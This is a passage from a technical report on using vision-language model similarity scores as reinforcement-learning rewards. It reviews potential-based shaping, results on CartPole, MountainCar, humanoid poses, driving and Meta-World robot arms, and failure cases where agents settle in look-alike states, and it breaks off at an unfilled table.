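Training can also draw an agent toward favourable errors. Imagine 100 poses of the arm, all at the same stage of the task, with independent errors of the same size as before. The largest positive error will be about +0.025 on average, which is as much as the agent would gain from 50 steps of real progress. Because the errors are fixed, they don't average out over repeated visits. The agent gets the same extra reward each time it reaches that pose, so training moves it there. More exploration makes this worse, since the largest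 error among 1,000 poses would be about +0.032 on average.

Some evidence suggests that appearance has this much influence. Zhou and colleagues took images of five Meta-World tasks from three viewpoints and mapped their CLIP vectors in two dimensions. The vectors clustered by viewpoint rather than by task. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robo-Dopamine* that exploring agents inevitably reach situations outside a reward model's training data, where the model may give spuriously high scores. If Huang and colleagues are right, such overestimates are more worrying than underestimates because only overestimates can weaken the guarantees on a learned policy.

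### Paying for changes in the score

Bonuses for progress caused problems long before vision-language models existed. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the bonus again on every lap.

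Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. It uses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, usually an estimate of how promising the state is. On moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With this bonus, a cyclist who completes a circle has to pay back what the first half of the lap earned. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are

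[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Over an episode of N steps, the bonuses add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The potentials of the states in between cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state, but it can influence where it ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above about 0.1, the agent earns more shaped reward by choosing the second state, even though its true reward is zero. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run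 out.

The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so only the true reward determines which policy is best. Potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking of actions in each state. If Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same amount for every action.

Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of added reward offers this guarantee without further assumptions about the environment. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the completion bonus that Zhang and colleagues add in *Reward-Zero*.

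In the valley example, let the potential Φ be the similarity score, with γ = 1 for simplicity and a single true reward of 1 for reaching the goal. We add up rewards from step 10, when the arm is in the look-alike state. An arm that stays there receives nothing until the last step, when the potential drops from 0.27 to zero, so its total is −0.27. An arm that goes on loses 0.05 on entering the valley, gains 0.06 on leaving it, loses 0.28 at the end and receives the true reward of 1, so its total is 0.73.

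Continuing now earns exactly 1 more than stopping, which is the size of the true reward. The arm loses 0.05 once on entering the valley and regains it on the other side, whereas with summed scores it lost 0.05 at each of 30 steps.

It may seem simpler to leave out γ and reward the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Tan and colleagues show why this is a mistake when the algorithm discounts later rewards. Over an endless episode, the plain differences add up to

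−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The part in square brackets is the discounted sum of the scores, so maximizing plain differences is the same as maximizing summed similarity. In the valley example with γ = 0.99, the arm loses 0.05 now and gains 0.06 thirty steps later. Discounting reduces the gain to 0.044, which is less than the loss, so without a true reward the arm gets a higher return by staying where it is.

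Tan and colleagues tested their version of potential-based shaping on three tasks with real robots. The average success rate was 85.0 percent with it and 41.3 percent without it. Without it, the robots tended to reach "good-enough" states and stop there. The progress scores came from a model trained on robot and human videos with labelled stages, so stalling short of the goal does not by itself mean that captions have left something out.

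### What a potential cannot supply

The guarantee concerns which policy is best, but the agent still has to find that policy. If Φ is flat, the bonus is close to zero everywhere and the agent has to search blindly. If Φ has a valley, the first step out of the look-alike state still reduces the reward by 0.05, which can deter an agent that has never reached the far side of the valley. The bonus is also a difference between neighbouring frames, where the signal-to-noise problem is worst. Shaping does limit the reward from a pose that scores too high. If the score is 0.025 too high, the agent gains that extra amount when the arm enters the pose and loses it when the arm leaves.

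To measure how much the quality of the potential matters, Müller and Kudenko used small generative models to judge which of two images was closer to the goal, then trained a network on those judgments. Adding the network's output directly to the sparse reward helped on two of the five main tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. Using the output as a potential improved on the sparse reward in all five.

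The models' answers about opening the door were correct 48.5 percent of the time, no better than always choosing the first image (49.5 percent), and shaping helped only slightly. Müller and Kudenko suspect that the simulator's solid black door, with its oddly shaped handle, looks too unlike the models' training images. They then replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy. Agents learned clearly faster once 60 percent of the labels were correct, and they still learned to open the door when every label was wrong. They could do so because they also received the true reward, whereas an agent following those labels alone would have learned to avoid opening the door.

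Potential-based shaping may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary bonuses for teaching a simulated humanoid to run, and found that it sped up learning only marginally, though it was less sensitive to the size of the bonuses. Most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without its theoretical guarantee.

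Many similarity rewards are meant for tasks that have no true reward, and potential-based shaping cannot supply one. If the final potential is zero, every policy earns −Φ(s₀), whether the robot arm opens the door or moves at random. If the final potential is kept, the similarity score of the last frame becomes the objective. *Tev* deliberately keeps it so that failed attempts still differ in reward. Unlike a CLIP score, its potential measures exact progress toward a known target, and the paper notes that keeping the final potential is safe only for that reason.

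### Four ways to use a similarity score

The same scores can give opposite incentives depending on how a reward uses them. The table shows several reward rules applied to the valley example from step 10 onward, with no true task reward.

| Reward | Stay at the look-alike | Go on to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all scores | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Plain differences, γ = 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Plain differences, γ = 0.99 | 0 | −0.006 |
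| 1 per step with a score above 0.275 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 per step with a score above 0.25 | 90 | 60 |
| Score of the last frame only | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Erratic scores between start and goal do the most harm when the reward is summed similarity, because the agent is rewarded for every frame along the way. Perfectly flat scores between those points would at least not mislead the agent in an episode of fixed length.

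Difference rewards remove the general level of the scores, so a background that lowers every score equally does no harm. They are also weak in the middle of the task, where frame-to-frame errors hide a slow rise in the score. With γ = 1, the total depends only on the first and last frames, and the goal's lead in the table is only 0.01.

A thresholded success signal ignores all variation below the threshold, so valleys and noise there do no harm, but the agent faces the usual difficulties of a sparse reward. The signal works only if end states score high and look-alikes score lower. In the example, only a threshold between 0.27 and 0.28 separates the two. Because scores also depend on photographic appearance, a change of lighting or camera could move both across a fixed threshold. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by setting the threshold from the scores an agent collects in its first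 10,000 steps in the environment.

Generative models need careful thresholds too. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model answering yes or no too often classified a robot's failed attempts as successful. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced the false positives in a sample of 40 hand-labelled attempts. Tan and colleagues likewise count a task as done when their model estimates at least 95 percent progress, and they use this success signal as the true reward in potential-based shaping. Shaping's guarantee then holds only relative to the model's judgment, so if a look-alike state passes the threshold, shaping preserves the incentive to reach it.

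One score per episode, as in RoboCLIP, avoids both the valley and the incentive to delay success, because no reward accumulates along the way. But the agent then gets a single number for perhaps a hundred actions and needs many attempts to work out which actions mattered. A score for only the last frame depends on the end state much as a threshold does. A score for the whole video could in principle also reflect how the agent got there, but only if the encoder registers the order of events. Huang and colleagues took reward models fine-tuned on expert play in three games and tested them on recordings that they had reversed, cut short or joined in the wrong order. The models still gave high scores to attempts that no longer fulfilled the instruction.

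*SRPO* (2025) also gives one score per attempt, but it compares videos with each other rather than with sentences. A success earns 1.0, and a failure earns a score based on how close its video representation is to those of successful attempts. Failures can therefore earn different rewards, and gaps in captions do not directly affect the comparison. The method needs at least one successful attempt for comparison, which an agent searching without guidance may never produce.

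## Training experiments that succeeded

Several agents have nevertheless learned tasks from similarity scores, some with no other reward. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents this way on two standard toy problems and on eight poses for a simulated humanoid.

### Balancing a pole and climbing a hill

In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. With the goal prompt "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", CLIP's score peaked when the pole was vertical and fell as it tilted to either side. Goal-baseline regularization had little effect on this pattern. The trained agents had a 100 percent success rate for most values of the regularization strength α.

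Standard CartPole ends the episode when the pole falls, so any positive reward per step teaches an agent to keep the pole up. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this rule so that success would depend on how CLIP scored the images.

In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the flag at the summit. Training with regularization failed on the standard line drawing, where the score had a poor slope. With realistic textures, agents succeeded every time for most values of α, the regularization strength. The score was highest near the summit in both versions, so the failure probably had more to do with scores along the way than with recognition of the end state.

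With textures and strong regularization, the plotted score resembled the profile of the hill. A score that rises with height on both sides of the valley rewards the car for swinging higher in either direction, which is how it builds up speed. Part of the success may therefore be luck, because the image-based score happened to reward the motion the car needed.

### Eight poses for a humanoid

The standard humanoid environment has a reward for standing up, based on the height of the robot's centre of mass, but no ready-made reward for poses such as the lotus position. For these poses, Rocamonde and colleagues used the plain cosine similarity from the largest publicly available CLIP model as the reward. They trained four times per pose with different random seeds, for 10 million steps each, and chose the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One of the authors then watched 100 episodes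 of that policy and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it.

| Pose | Prompt, after "a humanoid robot" | Success (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | 100 |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100 |
| Standing up | "standing up" | 100 |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | 100 |
| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100 |
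| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | 64 |
| Standing on one leg | "standing up on one leg" | 0 |
| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0 |

These were the first prompts the researchers tried. Neither other prompts nor regularization brought a major improvement on the three poses that fell short. On those poses, α = 0.2 did about as well as no regularization, and higher values did worse.

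The five full successes are more convincing in one respect because the researchers gave the rater the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four runs. If any run had produced a look-alike state that scored higher than real kneeling, the rater would have seen that instead. For these five poses, then, the best-scoring behaviour to emerge from 40 million steps of training was the pose itself, which is good evidence that the scores were high at the right end states.

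The percentages are weaker evidence of reliability. All 100 episodes for a pose come from one policy, the best of four by CLIP score, so they don't show how many of the four runs learned the pose. One author did all the rating, and the paper calls the evaluation basic and possibly biased, though it links to videos of the agents. The researchers had also tuned the training settings on kneeling, which may have made that task easier than it would be for a new user.

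### Changing the colours and the camera

The humanoid results depended on a change to the simulator's graphics. Rocamonde and colleagues gave the robot and the background more realistic colours, and replaced a camera that followed the robot with a fixed one that looked slightly downward. They then measured the effect on kneeling:

| Colours | Camera | Success (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36 |
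| Realistic | Original | 91 |
| Realistic | Fixed | 100 |

All three versions used the same sentence, CLIP model and robot body. The large gain from new colours alone therefore supports the claim that these rewards depend on a scene looking like an ordinary photograph. It also shows that a similarity reward can improve a great deal without changing the captions.

The success rates don't show where in the episode the new colours helped. They may have helped CLIP recognize the finished pose, score the movements that lead to it, or both. Plotting the score along one kneeling motion, rendered once in the old colours and once in the new, would help distinguish these possibilities.

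### Model size and the EPIC distance

Training a humanoid for every candidate reward is expensive, so the researchers also compared rewards using the EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Two reward functions can look different and still favour the same policy, for instance when one is twice the other or when they differ only by potential-based shaping. EPIC removes such differences before comparing the rewards. In these experiments, where the reward depends only on the state reached, it comes down to

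D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two rewards over a set of images. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect disagreement.

Suppose CLIP gives scores of 0.30 and 0.28 to two pictures of a kneeling robot, and 0.26 and 0.24 to two pictures of other poses. Humans label the first two pictures 1 and the others 0. The correlation between the scores and the labels is 0.89, and the distance between them is 0.23.

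To compare models of different sizes, an author labelled images from a kneeling run as showing the goal or not. The distance between CLIP's scores and these labels shrank smoothly as the models grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. Regularization reduced the distance at every size, and most of all for the small models. The trained agents did not improve smoothly:

| CLIP model, smallest to largest | Kneeling success (percent) |
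|---|---|
| RN50 | 0 |
| ViT-L-14 | 0 |
| ViT-H-14 | 0 |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 100 |

An average over many images can improve gradually while the highest-scoring pose changes all at once. Suppose that among a thousand labelled images, one pose that only resembles kneeling scores 0.31, while real kneeling scores 0.30. That one image barely affects the correlation, but an agent that finds the pose can hold it for the whole episode. If a slightly better model lowers that pose's score to 0.29, real kneeling becomes the most rewarding behaviour. This could explain the jump from 0 to 100 percent, though the published figures don't test it.

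The evidence for the jump is thin, with one task and two seeds per model. The smallest model comes from the original CLIP release, so it differs from the other three in architecture and training data as well as size. The labelled images came from a run that used the largest model, so they might not include a pose that only a smaller model scored too highly.

### A yes-or-no reward from contrasting prompts

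*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* reports successes with its thresholded reward, which does not measure progress toward the goal. An episode ended as soon as CLIP's output indicated that the goal had been achieved, and the agents never received the true reward during training.

The softmax compared the intended goal with other goals from the same environment, which the researchers drew at random and kept fixed throughout training. As an invented example, suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to the intended goal and 0.25 to each of two alternatives. With the similarities multiplied by 100, the softmax gives the intended goal a probability of

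1 / (1 + 2e⁻³) = 0.91

If dim lighting lowered all three similarities by 0.05, the probability would still be 0.91, but a threshold on the raw score might miss the success. A picture taken earlier in the attempt, with a similarity of 0.265 to the goal, would have a probability of 0.69. With a probability threshold of 0.8, neither that picture nor one from the very start would receive a reward.

The choice of alternatives also determines what the comparison can detect. If the goal is to lift one object and all the alternatives describe lifting other objects, the softmax may distinguish the right object from the others without measuring whether it has left the table.

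In Playhouse, a simulated home seen from the agent's viewpoint, the tasks were finding an object, lifting it, and placing it near another one. In AndroidEnv, an emulated phone, the agent used touchscreen gestures to open an app, either from a set of ten common ones or from a larger set that added fifty less familiar ones. In all tasks, the true reward on held-out goals rose along with the CLIP reward. A gap remained between the two because of CLIP's errors, but within the training budget the true reward never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising.

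Larger models again did better, across sizes from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They detected success in recorded Playhouse attempts more accurately, and agents trained on their outputs earned more true reward. But the reward was binary, so the models improved only at recognizing the finished task.

In a smaller experiment on captions, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" led to better agents for opening apps than "Open [app]". The researchers suspect that action verbs help less because CLIP learned from captions that describe what a picture shows. But the longer prompt also names the device and the type of image, so the verb may not be the only reason.

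### RoboCLIP with text alone

Sontakke and colleagues tested RoboCLIP's text rewards on three Meta-World tasks: closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The prompts described how the simulated objects looked, so the prompt for closing the door was "robot closing black box".

Before training, the researchers checked in the simulator whether RoboCLIP's whole-episode scores correlated with the true reward. They collected ten videos of each task with varying true rewards and scored each task's videos against every prompt. The correlation was highest when the prompt matched the task.

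They then pretrained agents on the text reward and trained them further on the task's true reward. After pretraining alone, the agents could complete the tasks, and they earned more than twice as much true reward as agents trained with two imitation-learning methods. They stayed ahead during the later training. But the imitation-learning methods usually need many demonstrations, and each had only one here.

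The pretraining also relied on the true task reward, because the researchers trained for a fixed number of steps and then used that reward to pick the best version of the policy. They acknowledge that this would be difficult in the real world, where a person would have to monitor the agent's progress. Rocamonde and colleagues selected policies by CLIP score, which doesn't require the true reward.

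All three text tasks involve pushing an object, which an arm can do without grasping it. A robot that flails near a drawer may well shut it by accident but is less likely to pull it open. The text reward was not enough to complete two harder tasks, pushing a coffee cup and opening a faucet, though the policy sometimes approached the object. Training on a single demonstration then improved performance by about 200 percent.

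*MVR* (2026) compared RoboCLIP-style rewards with the true task reward alone on a wider range of tasks and found a modest advantage. The comparison used the ViCLIP encoder and added the episode score to the task reward. Agents succeeded 51 percent of the time on average across ten Meta-World tasks, compared with 44 percent with the task reward alone. The added score raised success at unplugging a peg from 30 to 80 percent but lowered success at pushing an object back from 60 to 20 percent. Each task had five seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

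### What the successful tasks have in common

Almost all of these goals are states visible in a single image, such as an upright pole, a kneeling robot, an open app or a closed drawer. Many are also poses or conditions that caption writers routinely name, as the COCO verb counts showed for "sitting" and "standing".

However, a common name is not enough for a pose to be learned. People probably write "arms crossed" under photographs at least as often as "lotus position", yet the humanoid learned only the lotus position. The failed poses all closely resemble ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not detect such small differences in posture. Raising both arms, which succeeded every time, is also a variation on standing, but it changes the humanoid's outline far more than folding the arms across the chest.

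For standing on one leg, the researchers suggest a different explanation: the simulated robot has round feet, so balancing on one of them may be very hard or even impossible. This can't explain the trouble with hands on hips or crossed arms, since the robot stood on two legs without difficulty. CLIP may also have had trouble distinguishing standing on one leg from standing on two. One could test this by posing the robot by hand in both positions and using CLIP to score each image against the one-legged prompt. If the one-legged image scored higher, the problem would lie in the physics or the search.

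The robot's failure to cross its arms could also be a search problem. Standing normally might already earn nearly the full score for "standing up, with its arms crossed". Swinging the arms risks a fall, which would lose more reward than the correct pose could gain. The robot would then stay upright with its arms at its sides even if CLIP scored the correct pose slightly higher.

The successful humanoid tasks probably required little guidance between the starting position and the target pose. Their discount factor was 0.95, so a reward 20 steps ahead counted for 36 percent of an immediate one, and a reward 50 steps ahead for 8 percent. With discounting this steep, an agent gains little by passing through many low-scoring states to reach a high-scoring one. Either the scores improved along a short route to each pose, or the agents came close to the poses by chance.

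Opening an app may likewise take only a few gestures. MountainCar is the clearest exception, because the car must repeatedly move away from the flag before reaching it. Even there, the image depends on a single number, the car's position. Turning a door handle and pulling requires several coordinated movements, and Fu and colleagues found VLM-RM rewards inadequate for such tasks in Meta-World.

### Later humanoids

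*MVR* also compared the older rewards on nine tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for a more complex simulated robot. All agents received the normal task reward, and some also received a similarity reward. The table gives returns averaged over three seeds. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Task | Task reward only | With VLM-RM | With RoboCLIP-style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 850 |
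| Balance, simple | 257 | 654 | 216 |
| Balance, hard | 92 | 107 | 97 |
| Sit, simple | 822 | 294 | 554 |
| Sit, hard | 512 | 323 | 559 |
| Walk | 511 | 535 | 737 |
| Run | 648 | 15 | 501 |
| Climb stairs | 283 | 45 | 211 |
| Slide | 515 | 163 | 494 |

VLM-RM helped with standing and balancing but made running much worse. According to the paper, a single-image reward encourages the agent to repeat whichever pose best matches "running", while actual running requires the legs to alternate. Better recognition of still images would not solve this problem, because an agent can look like it is running in each image without running.

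VLM-RM lowered the return on both versions of the sitting task, even though sitting is a pose with a very common name, so the results don't fit a simple division between poses and movements. The camera angle may be partly responsible. In *MVR*'s own system, side views worked better than front or back views on the harder sitting task, probably because they show the distance between the robot and the chair more clearly.

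This comparison does not closely replicate the 2023 experiments. It used the ViT-H-14 model, which had failed to teach kneeling, and trained a separate network to approximate its scores. The results also varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation for simple balancing with VLM-RM was 335, about half the average.

### Driving

Driving is a harder test because "driving safely" has no single end state. *VLM-RL* (2024), not to be confused with VLM-RM, trained cars in the CARLA driving simulator with several similarity rewards and tested them on ten routes. One of the comparison methods, LORD, rewards images for being unlike the description of a collision.

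| Reward | Speed (km/h) | Routes completed successfully (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| VLM-RM | 0.20 | 0 |
| Thresholded CLIP similarity | 0.53 | 0 |
| CLIP similarity for each frame | 0.44 | 0 |
| LORD | 0.17 | 0 |
| LORD plus a reward for speed | 18.9 | 67 |
| VLM-RL | 19.3 | 93 |

The first four cars barely moved. VLM-RM's target prompt was "a car is driving safely", and a still image of a car parked on an empty road may match that description as well as an image of a moving one. A parked car is also unlikely to collide with anything, and a collision would end the episode and any further reward.

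VLM-RL got a much better result by relying less on CLIP. The system uses CLIP to compare an overhead picture with "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The difference between the two similarities sets a target speed. The reward then depends on how closely the car matches that speed, how well it stays centred in its lane and aligned with the road, and how steadily it drives. Most of the step-by-step guidance comes from ordinary vehicle measurements.

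Success was 75 percent with only the positive prompt and 77 percent with only the negative one, so the contrast between them seems to help. Both variants still use CLIP, so these figures don't show how well the vehicle measurements would work with a fixed target speed. LORD's jump from 0 to 67 percent after a speed reward was added suggests that these measurements matter a great deal.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) retrained the comparison methods in heavier traffic with pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. This time, cars using VLM-RM or the RoboCLIP-inspired reward averaged about 11 km/h during training, but they still completed fewer than one route per episode, compared with 3.97 for the new system. That system keeps the vehicle measurements and adds a generative model, Qwen3-VL, which describes current dangers in words for CLIP to compare with the camera image.

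Other driving projects have taken similar approaches. *Sky-Drive* (2025), a simulation platform, adopted VLM-RL's contrasting prompts. *DriveMind* (2025) warns that similarity to a goal sentence doesn't account for what a vehicle can physically do, and that VLM-RM may reward unsafe states that partly match the target description.

### Would larger models measure progress better?

Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger models to overcome most of CLIP's weaknesses, such as limited spatial reasoning, but they expect some problems to remain because a sentence may leave out part of what the person wants. Their experiment with model size and the one in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* support the prediction for recognizing end states, but neither measured how scores changed on the way to those states.

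Results in driving were more mixed. *VLM-RL* plotted the scores of four CLIP models during a side collision. The smallest model's score stayed nearly flat around −0.02, while the largest model's fell sharply to −0.14 before recovering. But a clearer score for this one event did not reliably lead to a better driver. The agent trained with the smallest model completed about as many routes as the one trained with the largest, and the agent trained with the second largest drove at only about 2 km/h. In the before/after tests of OpenCLIP, additional computing power brought no improvement.

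A single image also can't show how a scene has changed. Lundgren (2025), in *Shaping Rewards with Temporal Information to Guide Reinforcement Learning*, trained rewards that use earlier frames to capture this change. On six robot tasks, they performed 23.0 percent better than earlier methods on the thesis's measure of learning efficiency, and combining them with rewards for the current state raised the gain to 25.4 percent. The rewards were also trained on robot data, so the gains can't be credited to the extra frames alone, but a larger single-image model could not use those frames.

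A perfect contrastive model might reward partial progress toward a pose such as kneeling. In such a model, the cosine similarity between an image and a caption rises with the logarithm of the probability that people would give the image that caption. For example, people might write "kneeling" under 1 in 100,000 pictures of a standing robot, 1 in 1,000 pictures of a crouching one and 1 in 10 pictures of a kneeling one. Each step multiplies the probability by 100, so with CLIP's scale factor of 100, the similarity would rise by about 0.046 each time. The agent would gain as much reward for moving from standing to crouching as for moving from crouching to kneeling.

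If people caption a crouching robot as "crouching", and use "kneeling" as rarely as they do for a standing one, the score for "kneeling" stays flat until the robot's knees are almost on the floor. A larger model would then reproduce that flat stretch more accurately.

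## Training experiments that failed

Fu and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on ten Meta-World tasks, from closing a drawer to inserting a peg. The arms learned none of them from similarity rewards alone. Each run lasted a million steps, with five random seeds per task. Only the reward used camera images. The policies received the exact positions of the arm and the objects, so poor vision in the policy cannot explain the failures.

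Most of the experiments used LIV, the contrastive model that its developers trained further on kitchen videos. Fu and colleagues added its similarity score, weighted by 0.05, to a sparse task reward. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over the ten tasks. FuRL is Fu and colleagues' own method.

| Reward | Success (percent) |
|---|---|
| Similarity only (VLM-RM) | 0 |
| Similarity only, with goal-baseline regularization | 0 |
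| Sparse task reward only | 37 |
| Sparse reward plus CLIP similarity | 38 |
| Sparse reward plus LIV similarity | 28 |
| Sparse reward plus LIV similarity, scrambled | 24 |
| Sparse reward plus LIV similarity, with a second agent | 54 |
| FuRL without a goal picture | 70 |
| FuRL | 76 |

The zeros are informative because some of these tasks are easy to complete by accident. With only the sparse reward, the arm learned to close the drawer in every run. An arm rewarded only for similarity probably closed it by accident too, and if the closed drawer had scored highest, training should have taught the arm to close it again. In all five runs it ended up doing something else. The score therefore seems to have failed to rank the closed drawer highest, not just to guide the arm toward closing it. The wording may be partly responsible, since the instruction "Push and close a drawer" names an action,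 while Rocamonde and colleagues used only descriptions of states.

Adding CLIP similarity to the sparse reward made almost no difference on average. Adding LIV similarity lowered the average by 9 points, but this is weak evidence of harm. The CLIP average had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across the five seeds, and if the other averages varied as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 6 points. The losses with LIV were concentrated in tasks that involve opening something. Success fell from 80 to 40 percent for the window, from 20 to 0 for the drawer and from 50 to 0 for the door. (Each run counts as either a success or a failure, so five runs cannot produce 50 percent, and that figure may be a misprint.)

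The scrambled version serves as a control. It passes LIV's text and image vectors through two separate networks with random, fixed weights before taking the cosine, which should destroy any connection between the sentence and the picture. The agents did about as well with this score as with the real one, so whatever LIV had learned about the instructions was of little use to them.

### The arm beside the closed door

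These experiments included the door-opening run from the start of the report, in which the gripper moved to its final position without touching the handle. The paper describes the reward in this condition as similarity alone in one place and as similarity plus the task reward in another. The difference hardly matters, because the condition never produced a success, so the task reward never varied.

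The arm's behaviour is the clearest sign of a bias toward end states. The arm moved to where it would be after a successful attempt, which was easy to reach, but did not open the door as instructed. A flat score would have left it wandering, and a score that responded mainly to the word "door" should have drawn the gripper to the door. As the calculation for look-alike states showed, staying in such a position can yield more reward than going on to the goal.

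However, the evidence is a plot of one gripper's path, seen from above. All five runs on this task failed when LIV similarity was added, but Fu and colleagues don't report where the arm stopped in the other runs. A companion plot shows an arm hovering near a window without touching its handle, yet three of the five LIV runs on the window-closing task succeeded. A single failed run can therefore give a misleading picture of a task.

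The arm's position is also open to interpretation. Fu and colleagues describe it elsewhere as the right-hand corner, far from the door. Some irrelevant feature of the picture could have raised the score as the arm moved right, until it could go no further. It also isn't obvious how captions would produce this behaviour. "Open a door with a revolving joint" doesn't mention a gripper, and web captions probably didn't teach a model where a Meta-World gripper belongs once the door is open. Perhaps the picture scored well because the arm no longer hid the door, in which case the similarity between the arm's position and its position after a success would be a coincidence.

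Four rendered pictures could help settle this, with the arm in its starting or final position and the door shut or open. If moving the arm raised the score while opening the door barely did, the final position would be a true look-alike state.

The choice of model also matters. LIV was the default, and the arm never opened the door with it, which matches the plotted failure. The clearest example of an end-state bias therefore probably comes from LIV, which had additional training on videos of whole activities. When Fu and colleagues instead added similarity from plain CLIP, which was trained only on web images and captions, the arm opened the door in three of five runs.

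A comparison of 50 attempts each by an expert, a partly trained policy that never succeeded, and a random policy gives stronger evidence of look-alike states. The expert's scores overlapped heavily with those of the partly trained policy, some of whose states scored as high as the expert's finished state or higher. This shows that unfinished states can score too high, but it doesn't show that they resemble the end of the task.

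Fu and colleagues' explanation, domain shift between the training images and the simulator, is plausible given how much realistic colours improved the kneeling reward. But they didn't test it on their own tasks, since they changed neither the textures nor the camera. Domain shift alone could also explain why LIV's scores were wrong, but not why particular wrong states scored highest and the arm got stuck where it did.

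### Training the score to rank frames

FuRL leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains two small networks on top of it. One transforms the text vector, the other transforms the image vector, and the reward is the cosine between their outputs. Training uses pairs of frames in which one should score higher than the other:

loss = max(0, r(worse frame) − r(better frame) + 0.1)

If the better frame scores 0.22 and the worse one 0.25, the loss is 0.25 − 0.22 + 0.1 = 0.13, so training raises the better frame's score relative to the worse one's. The loss reaches zero once the better frame scores 0.1 higher.

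Before the agent's first success, FuRL compares pairs of frames from failed attempts using a picture of the finished task. It measures the distance from each frame's image vector to the picture's vector. If the two distances differ by more than 0.2, the closer frame counts as better.

Once the agent has succeeded, the method no longer needs the goal picture. It ranks frames from successful attempts above frames from failed ones, and each frame of a successful attempt above the frame ten steps earlier. These rules can conflict with what the pictures show. For example, the opening frames of a success and a failure may look identical, so no score can rank one above the other.

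An arm stuck beside a closed door never produces a first success, so FuRL adds a second agent that learns from the task reward alone. The two agents take turns controlling the arm within each episode, for 50 to 200 steps at a time, and learn from the same pool of experience. They stop taking turns once the pool contains 2,500 frames from successful attempts. Without the second agent, FuRL failed completely at pressing the button and opening the door.

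Adding the second agent to LIV similarity raised average success from 28 to 54 percent without changing the score. Much of the original failure may therefore have come from arms getting stuck rather than from a lack of useful information. But Fu and colleagues did not test two agents without a similarity reward, so some of the gain may come from the second explorer alone.

Ranking the frames raised success further, to 76 percent with the goal picture. The same method built on CLIP reached 70 percent. The advantage was smaller when the goal moved between episodes: FuRL reached 64.6 percent and the sparse reward reached 49.8 percent. No method learned to insert the peg or to pick up a puck and place it at a goal, tasks that both require the arm to grasp an object and then move it to the right place.

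FuRL may no longer rely much on the meaning of the instruction. Fu and colleagues train the small networks separately for each task, so the text vector is the same at every step. If the networks start from random weights, as in the scrambled control, the initial score has little to do with the instruction. The networks then learn to score progress from the goal picture and the agent's own successes.

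One experiment suggests that the wording of the instruction matters. Agents learned faster with "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" than with "Open a drawer", and they usually did poorly when the text was "None". The longer instruction names an intermediate step, but it also adds two colours, so the experiment can't show which addition helped.

### Following instructions in three games

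Huang and colleagues studied longer tasks, in which an agent must follow a series of instructions. They used the two-dimensional survival game *Crafter*, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and Minigrid, a grid world where the agent had to touch several objects in the right order. The walkthrough for *Montezuma's Revenge* had 97 instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder" and "jump to grab the key".

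At each step, the agent received as its reward the similarity between its recent play and the current instruction. Once the rewards for that instruction added up to 2, the system moved on to the next one. This makes false positive rewards especially harmful, because they can end an instruction before the agent completes it. If walking toward the ladder scores 0.2 per step, the total reaches 2 after ten steps, and the system starts rewarding the next instruction although the agent hasn't climbed down.

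Most similarity rewards use frozen models, but Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 80,000 pairs of expert play and instructions each for *Crafter* and Minigrid, and about 300 for *Montezuma's Revenge*. One model scored only the latest frame, and the other scored several together.

The models gave high scores to reversed, shortened and reordered play, and also when the researchers added "do not" to the instruction. They made these errors even though fine-tuning had included similar altered pairs as examples of mismatches. The single-frame model cannot avoid some of these errors, because one frame doesn't show the order of events.

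The researchers then trained agents on these rewards and compared them with agents that received a novelty bonus, which rewards unfamiliar observations without using instructions. The scores below combine success rates on all subtasks, and higher is better.

| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | *Crafter* |
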